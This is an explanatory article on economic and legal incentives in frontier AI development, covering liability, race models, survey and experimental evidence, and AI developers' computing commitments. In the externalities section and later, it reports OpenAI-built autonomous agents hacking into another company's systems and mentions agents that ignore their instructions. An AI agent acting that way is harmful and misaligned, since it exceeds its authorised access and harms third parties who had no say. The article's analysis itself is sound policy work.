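# Incentives in AI development and proposals to change them

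## Background: AI developers, their incentives and the law of harm

Incentives in AI development are the gains and losses that influence how a company decides how fast to build an advanced AI system, how long to test it and when to sell it. They became a subject of their own because of a suspected mismatch. A company that releases early keeps much of the reward for being early, while part of any damage falls on people who had no say in the decision. Economists call this kind of mismatch an externality, and lawyers have dealt with it for centuries. Most proposals for changing how AI companies behave borrow from economics or law.

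A developer is a company that designs, trains or substantially modifies an AI system. A deployer is a person or business that uses a developer's system in its own work or offers it to others. A hospital that summarises patient notes with another company's model is a deployer, and so is a start-up that sells a homework tutor running on such a model. Some companies are both developers and deployers.

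Three American developers sell the most capable models in late 2026. Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on its composite of capability tests, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind. Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from subscriptions and from businesses that pay by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. OpenAI has over 100 million paying users and earns about half its revenue from consumers and half from businesses, according to the Chinese finance portal 金融界, in *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Investors supply much of the rest of the two companies' money. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), and in November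 OpenAI was completing a funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide Anthropic's computing and resell its models, according to Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). Google is therefore Anthropic's supplier, reseller and competitor.

### Incentives and externalities

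An incentive is the difference a choice makes to the chooser's own gains and losses, not to other people's. In an example with invented figures, a developer can release a finished model today or spend three more months testing it. Waiting would cost the company $100 million in business lost to rivals. The tests would cut the chance of a $2 billion accident from 8% to 1%, preventing an average of $140 million in damage (7% of $2 billion).

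If the company expects to pay for all the damage it causes, waiting leaves it $40 million better off, so it has an incentive to test. If it expects to pay for only a quarter, the tests save it $35 million but cost it $100 million, so it has an incentive to release, even though the model is just as dangerous. More generally, early release is profitable whenever G > s × r × H, where G is what the company gains by releasing now, s is the share of the harm it expects to bear, r is the reduction in risk from waiting, and H is the size of the harm.

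The remaining three quarters of the expected damage, $105 million, is an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. For example, someone who drives into town at rush hour waits in traffic but also slightly lengthens the wait for every driver behind, and pays nothing for that. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) describes an AI example from July 2026, when swarms of autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) created by OpenAI hacked into another company's systems. The initial cost of the intrusion, whatever it was, fell on a company that had taken no part in deciding how OpenAI built or tested those agents.

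Externalities can also be positive. A customer who gets a useful model three months sooner may gain far more than the price, so counting only accidents overstates the case for delay. However, much of the $100 million that the cautious company loses is not a loss to society, because a rival serves the same customers, though the company still bears the full loss. Gains and losses also need not be financial. A founder who believes that a competitor would handle the technology recklessly has a reason to develop it first, apart from any profit.

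### How the law moves the cost of harm

Accident law can make whoever caused a harm pay some of its cost. It starts from the duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to others. For example, drivers owe this duty to pedestrians. The kind of liability determines whether there has to be a breach of the duty and what follows from one. The details vary between countries and between US states.

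Suppose a chatbot gives a user the wrong dose for a medicine and the user falls ill. Negligence makes a developer liable for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care, so the user would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it (perhaps by never testing medical answers) and thereby caused the illness. If the developer had tested as thoroughly as a sensible company would and the chatbot still gave the wrong dose, the user would bear the loss. Strict liability applies whether or not the developer took reasonable care, so the user would need to prove only that the answer caused the illness. American courts have traditionally kept strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, that stay dangerous however carefully people do them.

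Product liability law holds makers and sellers liable for harm from defective design, manufacture or warnings. It combines strict liability with negligence. Under strict liability, a carmaker is liable for a bad weld even if its inspections were excellent. In design cases, many US courts ask whether a safer and affordable alternative existed, which is close to asking whether the maker took reasonable care. Software has little equivalent to a bad weld because every copy is the same, so a claim over the chatbot would need to show a defect in its design (it answers dosage questions with no check on the figures) or its warnings (the user had no reason to doubt the number). This assumes that a chatbot counts as a product, which developers have reason to contest.

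Lawsuits come after harm, but other rules apply before it, such as a licence, which a company must hold before it may operate or sell, or an audit, in which outsiders inspect its systems and practices. Acting early is difficult because somebody has to know what to require. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) called this an "evidence dilemma", since early rules may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed. Courts can look at what actually happened, but only after the harm, and a payment cannot undo a death. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle a case over social media addiction, according to *The Like Button Helped Social Media Put Profit Over People* (2026) by Rosenstein, who helped create the button as a young engineer at Facebook.

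Laws that act before harm and laws that act after it overlap, because a company that expects to lose a lawsuit has a reason to be careful now. In the first example, the developer tests because of what it expects to pay. Duties to report incidents also belong partly to both groups, since they begin with a failure and aim to prevent the next one. They work only if companies report. LawAI noted in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software components, and attributed this partly to uncertainty about what the European law covers.

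Much of what developers do in advance about risk is voluntary. Some publish safety frameworks, which are policies on the tests and safeguards they require before training or releasing a model. In their February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that had published or updated one in 2025. At the time of the report, only a few jurisdictions had begun to make such practices legal requirements.

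### The Center for Humane Technology and the argument from social media

The Center for Humane Technology is a US nonprofit that treats harmful technology as mainly a problem of incentives. Its *About Us* page traces its history to the early 2010s, when Tristan Harris was a design ethicist at Google. Harris came to think that apps and websites were competing for attention in ways that damaged people's concentration, relationships and mental health, and wrote a presentation asking for restraint. The presentation spread widely and led to a movement called "Time Well Spent". In 2018 Harris founded the Center with two other technologists, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando.

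The original diagnosis concerned the advertising business model. A social network that sells advertising earns more the longer people stay, so its designers add features that keep them there, such as red notification badges, endless feeds and rewards that arrive at unpredictable moments. The Center for Humane Technology's *The Issues* sums up the reasoning with a line from the investor Charlie Munger, "Show me the incentive, and I'll show you the outcome", and adds that changing the incentive will change the outcome. Rosenstein's account of the like button fits this reasoning. The engineers meant the button to connect people, but it became a tool for holding their attention because holding attention made money.

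In March 2023 Harris and Raskin applied the diagnosis to AI in a talk. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma*, people inside the industry had brought their worries to the Center, and its staff recognised a familiar pattern of competitive pressure, business models that exploit human weaknesses, and capabilities growing faster than anyone's ability to steer them. The Center's *The Three Rules of Humane Tech* (2023) summarises the general theory: a new technology creates new responsibilities; if it confers power, it starts a race; and if the racers do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy. The Center has since turned to policy, with a liability framework in 2024 and a wider set of principles, the AI Roadmap, in 2026.

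Harris (2025), in *The Narrow Path*, gave two reasons why the stakes should be higher this time. First, progress in rocketry does little for biotechnology, whereas progress in general intelligence speeds up every field at once, so the leader stands to gain more than any single market offers. Second, AI systems make their own decisions in new situations, which makes them hard to control. The Center for Humane Technology's *AI in Society* lists harms that would fall on people outside the companies, including lost jobs, synthetic media that erodes trust, and dangerous capabilities in the hands of criminals. Most of these harms are externalities in the strict sense.

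The analogy with social media holds only in part. Anthropic sells no advertising, so the argument that advertising revenue leads to endless scrolling does not apply to it directly. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Roadmap* answers that people who grow emotionally dependent on a chatbot keep chatting, which produces data that improve the product. That is plausible for companion apps and for consumer chatbots generally, but it seems a poor description of a company paying by the token to have its software rewritten. The race to be first is the stronger part of the case, since it would exist whatever the companies sold. The analogy also relies on Harris's claim that engagement-driven design caused the anxiety and depression of a generation, and researchers still disagree about how much of that social media caused.

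The Center for Humane Technology also uses "duty of care" more loosely than a court would. Its policy page assigns the duty to policymakers and civil society as well as developers, and includes in it promoting the long-term good of society. Nobody could sue for breach of a duty that broad. The page also recommends legal duties of care and clear liability for developers, and only this narrower proposal would affect incentives.

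### "Someone else will"

Much of the Center for Humane Technology's argument rests on a claim about how people in the industry reason. Harris says AI builders are left thinking "if I don't build it, someone else will", and the AI Roadmap attributes the same thought to governments. In the Center's podcast episode *Here’s Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, Harris called the result a multipolar trap, in which each party does something all of them would rather avoid because any party that holds back loses to the others.

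This claim needs testing, and one of its two parts could be true without the other. One part concerns the market, and whether a rival would soon supply an equally good model if a developer held one back. At the top this looks likely. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of its index in October, the best Anthropic model scored 58 and the best OpenAI model 57. A replacement from further down the ranking would be worse or slower to arrive. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, scored 46. So little might change if only one of the leaders stopped, but a good deal could change if both did.

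The other part is whether executives are motivated by the thought or merely find it convenient. Barrett took the second view. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September 2026 calling for slower development, Barrett replied that Amodei should in that case slow down Anthropic. On this reading, talk of industry-wide rules is a way to put off self-restraint. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's stock-market filing to mean that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever others do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A company could take that position because it sincerely believes in the trap or because it wants an excuse, so the position alone doesn't show its motive. The Center does not accept that the trap is inescapable, either. Its 2023 rules include the charge that developers wrongly believe they could never agree with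 their competitors on a safer pace.

Proposals for changing the incentives take four approaches, each affecting a different part of the decision about whether to spend three more months on tests. Liability law raises the share of the $2 billion in harm that the developer expects to pay. Insurance and taxes make the company pay something for an 8% chance of disaster before anyone knows whether the disaster will come. Changes in corporate control leave the costs and benefits the same but change who weighs them, for instance by giving board seats to people with no financial stake in an early release. The fourth approach is a common rule that binds all competing developers at once. If every rival has to run the same three months of tests, customers cannot leave for one that skipped them, and most of the $100 million cost of waiting disappears.

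## How competition to be first speeds up development

In the background example, a developer that spent three extra months on tests lost $100 million because rivals took its customers. The size of such a loss depends on how much being first is worth and on what rivals do during the delay. Economists have modelled such races since the late 1970s, mostly for patents, where a loser forfeits only its own investment. AI race models add the risk that the winner's system goes badly wrong, which would harm its rivals as well as the winner, and possibly everyone else.

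### The first formal model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the first formal model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

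Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. A team that lowers its level of precautions, s, by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. However, with n teams it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and making those victories more dangerous reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The teams keep lowering s until the gain and loss are equal, at s = μ/(e × n), or take full precautions if that exceeds 1. Extra teams lower s because each team has less chance of winning, and therefore less to lose by making a victory dangerous. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take full precautions and there is no risk, while five teams choose s = 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

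The risk rises as the teams learn more about their capabilities. If each of the two teams learns its own capability, the risk rises from zero to 33%, because a team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to stay in contention. If they also learn each other's capability, the risk rises to 42%. If the leader is ahead by Δ and takes precautions s, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own precautions to just under s − Δ. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while accepting defeat is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore accepts defeat only if s is at most Δ/e, so a leader with a narrow lead takes hardly any precautions.

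However, adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters far more than corner-cutting. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the formulas give a 3% risk with two teams and 1.3% with five.

The model is now mainly of historical interest. Its teams decide once and never respond to rivals, they have no customers, and μ and e are not tied to any measurable quantity. But it showed that sensible teams could knowingly accept a serious chance of a disaster that would ruin them too.

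### What one more month of delay has to be worth

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asked how much a one-month delay must improve safety before a developer accepts it. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable, and a larger share lets it reach the end of the period sooner. A catastrophe at any one developer wipes out the value of all of them.

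Let V be the reduction in hazard if the whole industry waits one more month, where hazard is the danger of catastrophe added up over the period. When the hazard is small, reducing it by 0.01 lowers the probability of catastrophe by about one percentage point. If only one of N similar developers waits, the hazard falls by V/N.

Waiting costs that developer in two ways. Its profits arrive a month later, which costs it r, the monthly discount rate (in the background section, r stood for the reduction in risk). It also becomes less likely to win the prize, meaning the extra profit that goes to whichever company ends up as the commercial leader. The contest strength κ measures how much timing matters, since each month of head start raises a company's odds against any one rival by a proportion of roughly κ. Among N evenly matched companies, a month's delay therefore cuts the chance of winning by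 a fraction κ(N−1)/N. If the prize makes up a share π of everything a company can expect to be worth, the delay costs it κ(N−1)π/N. A developer acting alone accepts the month if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N−1)π/N

or, multiplying both sides by N,

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π.

If all the developers wait a month together, the hazard drops by the full V and no developer falls behind the others, so the delay is worthwhile whenever V ≥ r.

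Gan's main example has three developers (N = 3), with a discount rate of r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. If one developer waits a month alone, its chance of winning falls by a twentieth, from 33.3% to about 31.7%. The prize makes up half of the developer's expected value, so that value falls by 2.5%, and discounting brings the total loss to 2.75%. But waiting alone reduces the hazard by only a third as much as if all three waited, so V has to reach 8.25% (Gan rounds this to 8.3%) before the wait is worthwhile. If the three acted jointly, they would accept the wait at a V of 0.25%, which is 1/33 as high.

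These hurdles determine the speed of development. In Gan's example, a month of delay is worth more in a fast race, when safety research has had little time, than in a slow one, so developers speed up until V reaches their hurdle. When they race separately, they put half of their computing power into capability research, get through the takeoff period in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they put 0.06% into it, take 69 months and face a 6% chance. The period lengthens less than fourfold despite this cut because their computing power doubles every six months whatever they decide.

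The common rule in this comparison is the one that would earn the companies the most in total. It leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and the benefit to customers of having better AI sooner. So 69 months is not an estimate of the best pace for society, which could be slower or faster.

### The contest and the hazard externality

The racing hurdle differs from the joint hurdle for two reasons. The first is the contest for the prize, in which a company with a head start gains only by reducing its rivals' chances of winning, so the industry as a whole gains nothing. The second is an externality, because a catastrophe would destroy all three companies but each counts only its own loss. Gan calculated the effect of removing each one. Without the contest, a lottery would award the prize to one of the companies, regardless of when each arrived. Without the externality, each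 company would count the full loss that its research threatens to cause across the industry.

| | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Externality removed, contest kept | 2.75 | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Contest removed, externality kept | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
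| Common rule (both removed) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. That is 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91%. If the externality is removed first, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 27 points, or 39%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that ignores two thirds of the hazard gives triple weight to every private gain from speed, so the 2.5% that the contest is worth to it counts as 7.5% in the hurdle. Neither order is the correct one, and Gan also reports the average of the two shares, 65%. Quoting the 91% alone as the share of the danger that comes from competing for the prize would be misleading.

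### What these figures rest on

The 18 months is an assumption that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also took from it the number of companies, the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and a 40% chance under a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan then assumed that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, and chose κ to match. At that speed a month of delay is worth 8.3%, but discounting and the externality together explain only 0.75%, so the contest had to account for the rest. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be if companies did race at that speed despite that much danger, but not whether it really is that strong.

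With a contest strength (κ) of 0.075, a company a full year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would win the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three were level. That advantage does not look extreme, but the results are sensitive to κ. If κ is halved, racing developers devote 8% of their computing power to capability research and take 29 months to finish, while if it is doubled, they devote as much as they can and finish in under 15 months.

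The results depend even more on the assumed 75% probability of catastrophe in a full-speed takeoff. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median probabilities between 5% and 10%, although these are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff and so should be lower. When Gan reran the model with 25%, the racing hurdle fell to 1.7% a month, the gap between racing and the common rule shrank from 69 points to 21, and the contest's average share dropped to 44%. Below about 12%, the contest isn't needed to explain the assumed speed, because impatience and the externality alone would push developers past that speed.

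The model's results also depend on safety research making progress during a delay. In the main example, an extra year of research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. If researchers learned nothing during the delay, waiting would only prolong the exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow developers down. Gan also fixes each developer's safety research at 5% of its computing power and leaves out revenue from customers, so a company in this model cannot attract business by being safer.

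### Whether more danger brings more caution

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) quickly and making it safe. AGI means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. In the model, splitting the same resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

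Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival is certain to build AGI, with a 30% chance of a catastrophe in which every company would lose 100. A company that stays out expects to lose 30. If it joins, the danger rises to 35%, but it gets an even chance of a prize worth 40 whenever there is no catastrophe. It then expects to lose 35 and gain 13. The net loss of 22 is smaller than 30, so it joins. Both companies would prefer that neither built AGI.

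This offers another explanation for why executives call for industry-wide rules while racing ahead, which Barrett suspected was a way to put off self-restraint. A company may want a rule for everyone because it would profit from a slower race but cannot bring one about by itself. The models differ on how much it could slow the race alone. According to UChicago Harris, rivals should respond to a credible commitment to caution by slowing down too, whereas in Gan's main example they slow down only part of the way.

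Gan's results on the number of competitors are similar but less clear-cut. If each new developer brings its own computing power while the industry's total hazard at a given speed stays the same, the racing hurdle rises from 5.0% a month with two developers to 10.6% with four. If each new developer adds hazard of its own, individual developers may slow down as their number grows, but the total danger still rose in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

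*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also describes conditions under which competitors deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it, and rejects the idea that a large enough shared catastrophe would hold them back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached a more hopeful result by letting two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. In their model, safety research advances at a constant speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no risk while the leading firm's technology stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

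Racing together, instead of keeping pace with safety research, adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate of both firms' profits. If the hazard of racing is lower than that, they race. If it is between that and (1 − g)α, both would be better off keeping pace, but each does best to race if it expects the other to, so either outcome can last. Above (1 − g)α, racing without pause is no longer stable, because a firm that is ahead gains by holding back for a while even if its rival never does. In one example, Fudenberg and Koh use g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 and a hazard of 0.9, which falls between the two boundaries of 0.5 and 1. A leader whose rival will race regardless gets 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by holding back first, so a difference of under 2% is enough to keep the race going.

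The multipolar trap that Harris describes exists only when the hazard is in the middle range. At low hazard, both firms profit more from racing than from restraint, so they would race even if they trusted each other completely. The race could still be bad for society because of losses to outsiders, which the model leaves out, but the firms would not fix this by agreement because neither would want one.

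Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about whether companies should know about each other's progress. A firm that can hide a new model before release can build up a lead before its rival reacts, and in the middle range a long enough delay makes restraint impossible to sustain. The two papers differ because Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams decide only once, so teams can use knowledge of a rival only to judge how far they must cut their own precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's repeated version, firms can respond to each other, so visibility deters cheating. AI companies release models several times a year and watch one another closely, so the repeated version seems to describe them better, at least for models they have already released.

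### An experiment with paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. However, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the fraction of Unsafe moves, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

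In a game of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 each in the 10% group, but only 7 in the 90% group. However, a player whose opponent always chose Safe had an incentive to choose Unsafe once. That single move was enough to win the whole prize, and even in the 90% group a player who made it could expect about 99 points.

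The researchers registered two main predictions in advance: that players would choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, would predict Unsafe moves. The results supported neither prediction. Among the 338 participants in the main regressions, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, players did so 64% of the time.

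The researchers arrived at the finding in the title by searching for other patterns after these predictions had failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it. The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent's last move had been Unsafe. The odds were about 2.4 times as high in one regression and 1.9 times as high in a fuller one. In the type of regression that the researchers had registered beforehand, the effect was smaller and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

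The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, the trailing player was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was statistically significant (p = 0.048) only when the regression controlled for each player's first move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect of trailing was in the opposite direction.

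Every participant had a rival, so without a comparison group developing alone, the experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less safe. The setback also fell only on the player who had taken the risk, which should have encouraged more care than a company takes when others bear part of the damage. The most useful result is probably that players copied their rivals' choices. Answering Unsafe with Unsafe can escalate quickly, but the same habit rewards a rival for playing safe, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms rely on something similar to hold each other to a slower pace.

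Experts are more worried about competition than this evidence alone would justify. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. Competitive dynamics, meaning developers or states rushing out unsafe systems to gain an advantage, scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest score. On average, the experts gave a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would lead to catastrophic harm (for example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) within five years if nobody added new safeguards. These figures are opinions, and the experts had no record of past AI catastrophes to base them on.

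### Whether companies can compete on safety

In most of these models, safety only slows a company down, but it can also attract customers. Passengers, for example, avoid airlines that crash. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made an early version of this argument for AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They counted market forces, along with liability and regulation, among the incentives for responsible development, because companies have a reason to make safe products if customers want them and can recognise them. They did not think market forces would always be enough, since customers may be unable to judge how safe a system is, and the harm may fall on someone else.

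In the background example, suppose an untested model also has a 20% chance of a public failure, such as deleting customers' files, which would cost the developer $600 million in cancelled contracts. If three months of tests cut that chance to 3%, they would save $102 million on average. That is slightly more than the $100 million cost of waiting, so the developer would test even if it never had to pay damages.

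This requires a buyer who suffers from the failure, notices it and can go elsewhere. A business that pays by the token to have its software rewritten meets all three conditions, because it finds broken code within days and can send the next job to a competitor whose best model scores about as well. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient notes meets them less fully, because an error may take months to surface and the patient bears most of the harm. A customer choosing between models has even less reason to consider the losses of the company that OpenAI's agents hacked in July 2026.

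Even buyers who care about rare disasters can hardly tell from developers' records which ones are safer. A developer with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year has a 95% chance of a clean record after five years, and one that is ten times safer has a 99.5% chance. The safer company therefore earns little for its extra spending on safety. Outside testing could help if the tests measured the rare failures and buyers believed the results.

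When customers can switch easily, they leave a cautious developer sooner, so it loses more business with each month of delay. But they also come back when its model is ready, so arriving first has less effect on who leads in the end, and κ in Gan's model would be lower. The near-tie between Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models suggests that early leads have not lasted so far. It is weaker evidence about the prize in Gan's model, which goes to the winner at the end of the takeoff period, when a lead might be much harder to reverse.

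Some of the failures that annoy customers also endanger other people. An agent that ignores its instructions, for example, causes trouble for the business using it long before it threatens anyone else, so buyers push developers to fix that fault. This pressure probably fades once such failures become too rare for an ordinary customer to notice, even if the remaining ones could do the most damage.

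## How investors and computing costs push toward early release

In the race models, a developer that delays is less likely to come first. A company that sells its AI models also loses sales each month it holds back a finished one, while still paying for computers it ordered long before. Its investors, suppliers and staff may also want an early release, since their returns depend on its sales. Anthropic's stock-market filings of October and November 2026 let readers check much of this against contracts and accounts. OpenAI, which has not listed its shares, publishes far less.

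### Capacity ordered years ahead

Advanced AI runs on specialised chips in large data centres, which take years to finance and build. A developer therefore has to order computing capacity before it knows how many customers it will have. Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Other companies own the buildings and chips, and they can raise the money for them because Anthropic has promised to pay.

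Some of these promises are very hard to escape. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic can end each agreement only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the problem.

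The full list of commitments is much longer and totals $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). An amendment of 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, about half of it due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). However, Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, counted $213.8 billion of arrangements that are not fixed, because they either depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or include a right to terminate. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI, for example, could cost up to $120.5 billion, but from early 2027 either side can cancel them on 90 days' notice.

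Anthropic's customers have promised to pay it far less than it has promised to pay its cloud providers. Businesses that pay by usage supplied about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come and had committed to pay the three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion. It told investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

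The last part of the mechanism is that a model earns the most before rivals match it. The evidence for this is suggestive. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown partly to a period when its models compared poorly with competitors' in practical use. Seasonal demand may also have contributed. Price reductions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Nolan suggested that competitors' price cuts may have prompted them, but some of the reductions came with Anthropic's own new models, and software companies often lower prices as their costs fall.

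### The cost of waiting one month

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer earns $2 billion a month from its current model. It pays $1.8 billion a month for computing under long contracts and $400 million for everything else. It has just finished a better model, which would bring in another $600 million a month until a rival releases an equally good one six months from now. After that, lower prices would cut the extra revenue to $100 million a month. The new model would run on capacity the developer is already paying for.

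| Next month, in $ million | Release now | Wait a month |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,600 | 2,000 |
| Contracted computing | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Other costs | 400 | 400 |
| Profit or loss | +400 | −200 |

Waiting costs the developer $600 million. This excludes the $1.8 billion computing bill, which the developer owes whether or not it waits.

Fixed computing contracts encourage early release because the developer pays for the computing even if it waits. Suppose serving the new model's customers takes $250 million of computing a month. A developer that pays by use would save that amount by delaying release for a month, so the delay would cost it $350 million overall. Under a fixed contract, the same delay would cost $600 million. If a month of tests would reduce the damages that the developer expects to pay by $450 million, it would run the tests if it paid by use but skip them under a fixed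 contract. In the terms of the background section, the contract raises G, the gain from releasing now, and leaves the danger unchanged.

The $600 million figure is based on the rival arriving on the same date whatever the developer does. If the rival's model is partly a copy and always arrives six months after the original, a delay postpones the profitable period without shortening it. If the developer also replaces the model at the end of the year regardless of the delay, waiting a month would cost only $100 million.

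Computing costs can also force a developer that is short of cash to release a model. A developer with $10 billion in the bank can easily absorb a $200 million monthly loss, but one with $100 million would have to borrow, sell shares or release the model, even if it was dangerous.

Anthropic currently seems closer to the pay-as-you-go case than its long contracts suggest. It bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors, because demand had exceeded its long-term capacity. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said that a company in this position has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and perhaps more expensive capacity elsewhere. Holding back a popular model would save some of this short-term spending. Anthropic plans to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity, which will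 lower its costs but make more of them fixed.

### How long the companies could afford to wait

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million, compared with a $974 million profit in the previous quarter. Nolan reports that the company attributed the operating loss mainly to short-term computing, along with a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes convertible into Anthropic's shares.

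In November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. Investors paid $83 each for 1.127 billion shares, a total of $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately at the same price. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

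The sale brought the total available to Anthropic to more than $260 billion. That includes the $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit that it had at the end of September, before subtracting what it has spent since then. Its commitments for the twelve months after September come to $70.7 billion, and operating expenses at the third-quarter rate would also be about $70 billion a year. If costs stopped rising, Anthropic could pay its bills for more than three years without selling anything. Costs will keep rising, but the company can certainly afford to test a model for another month.

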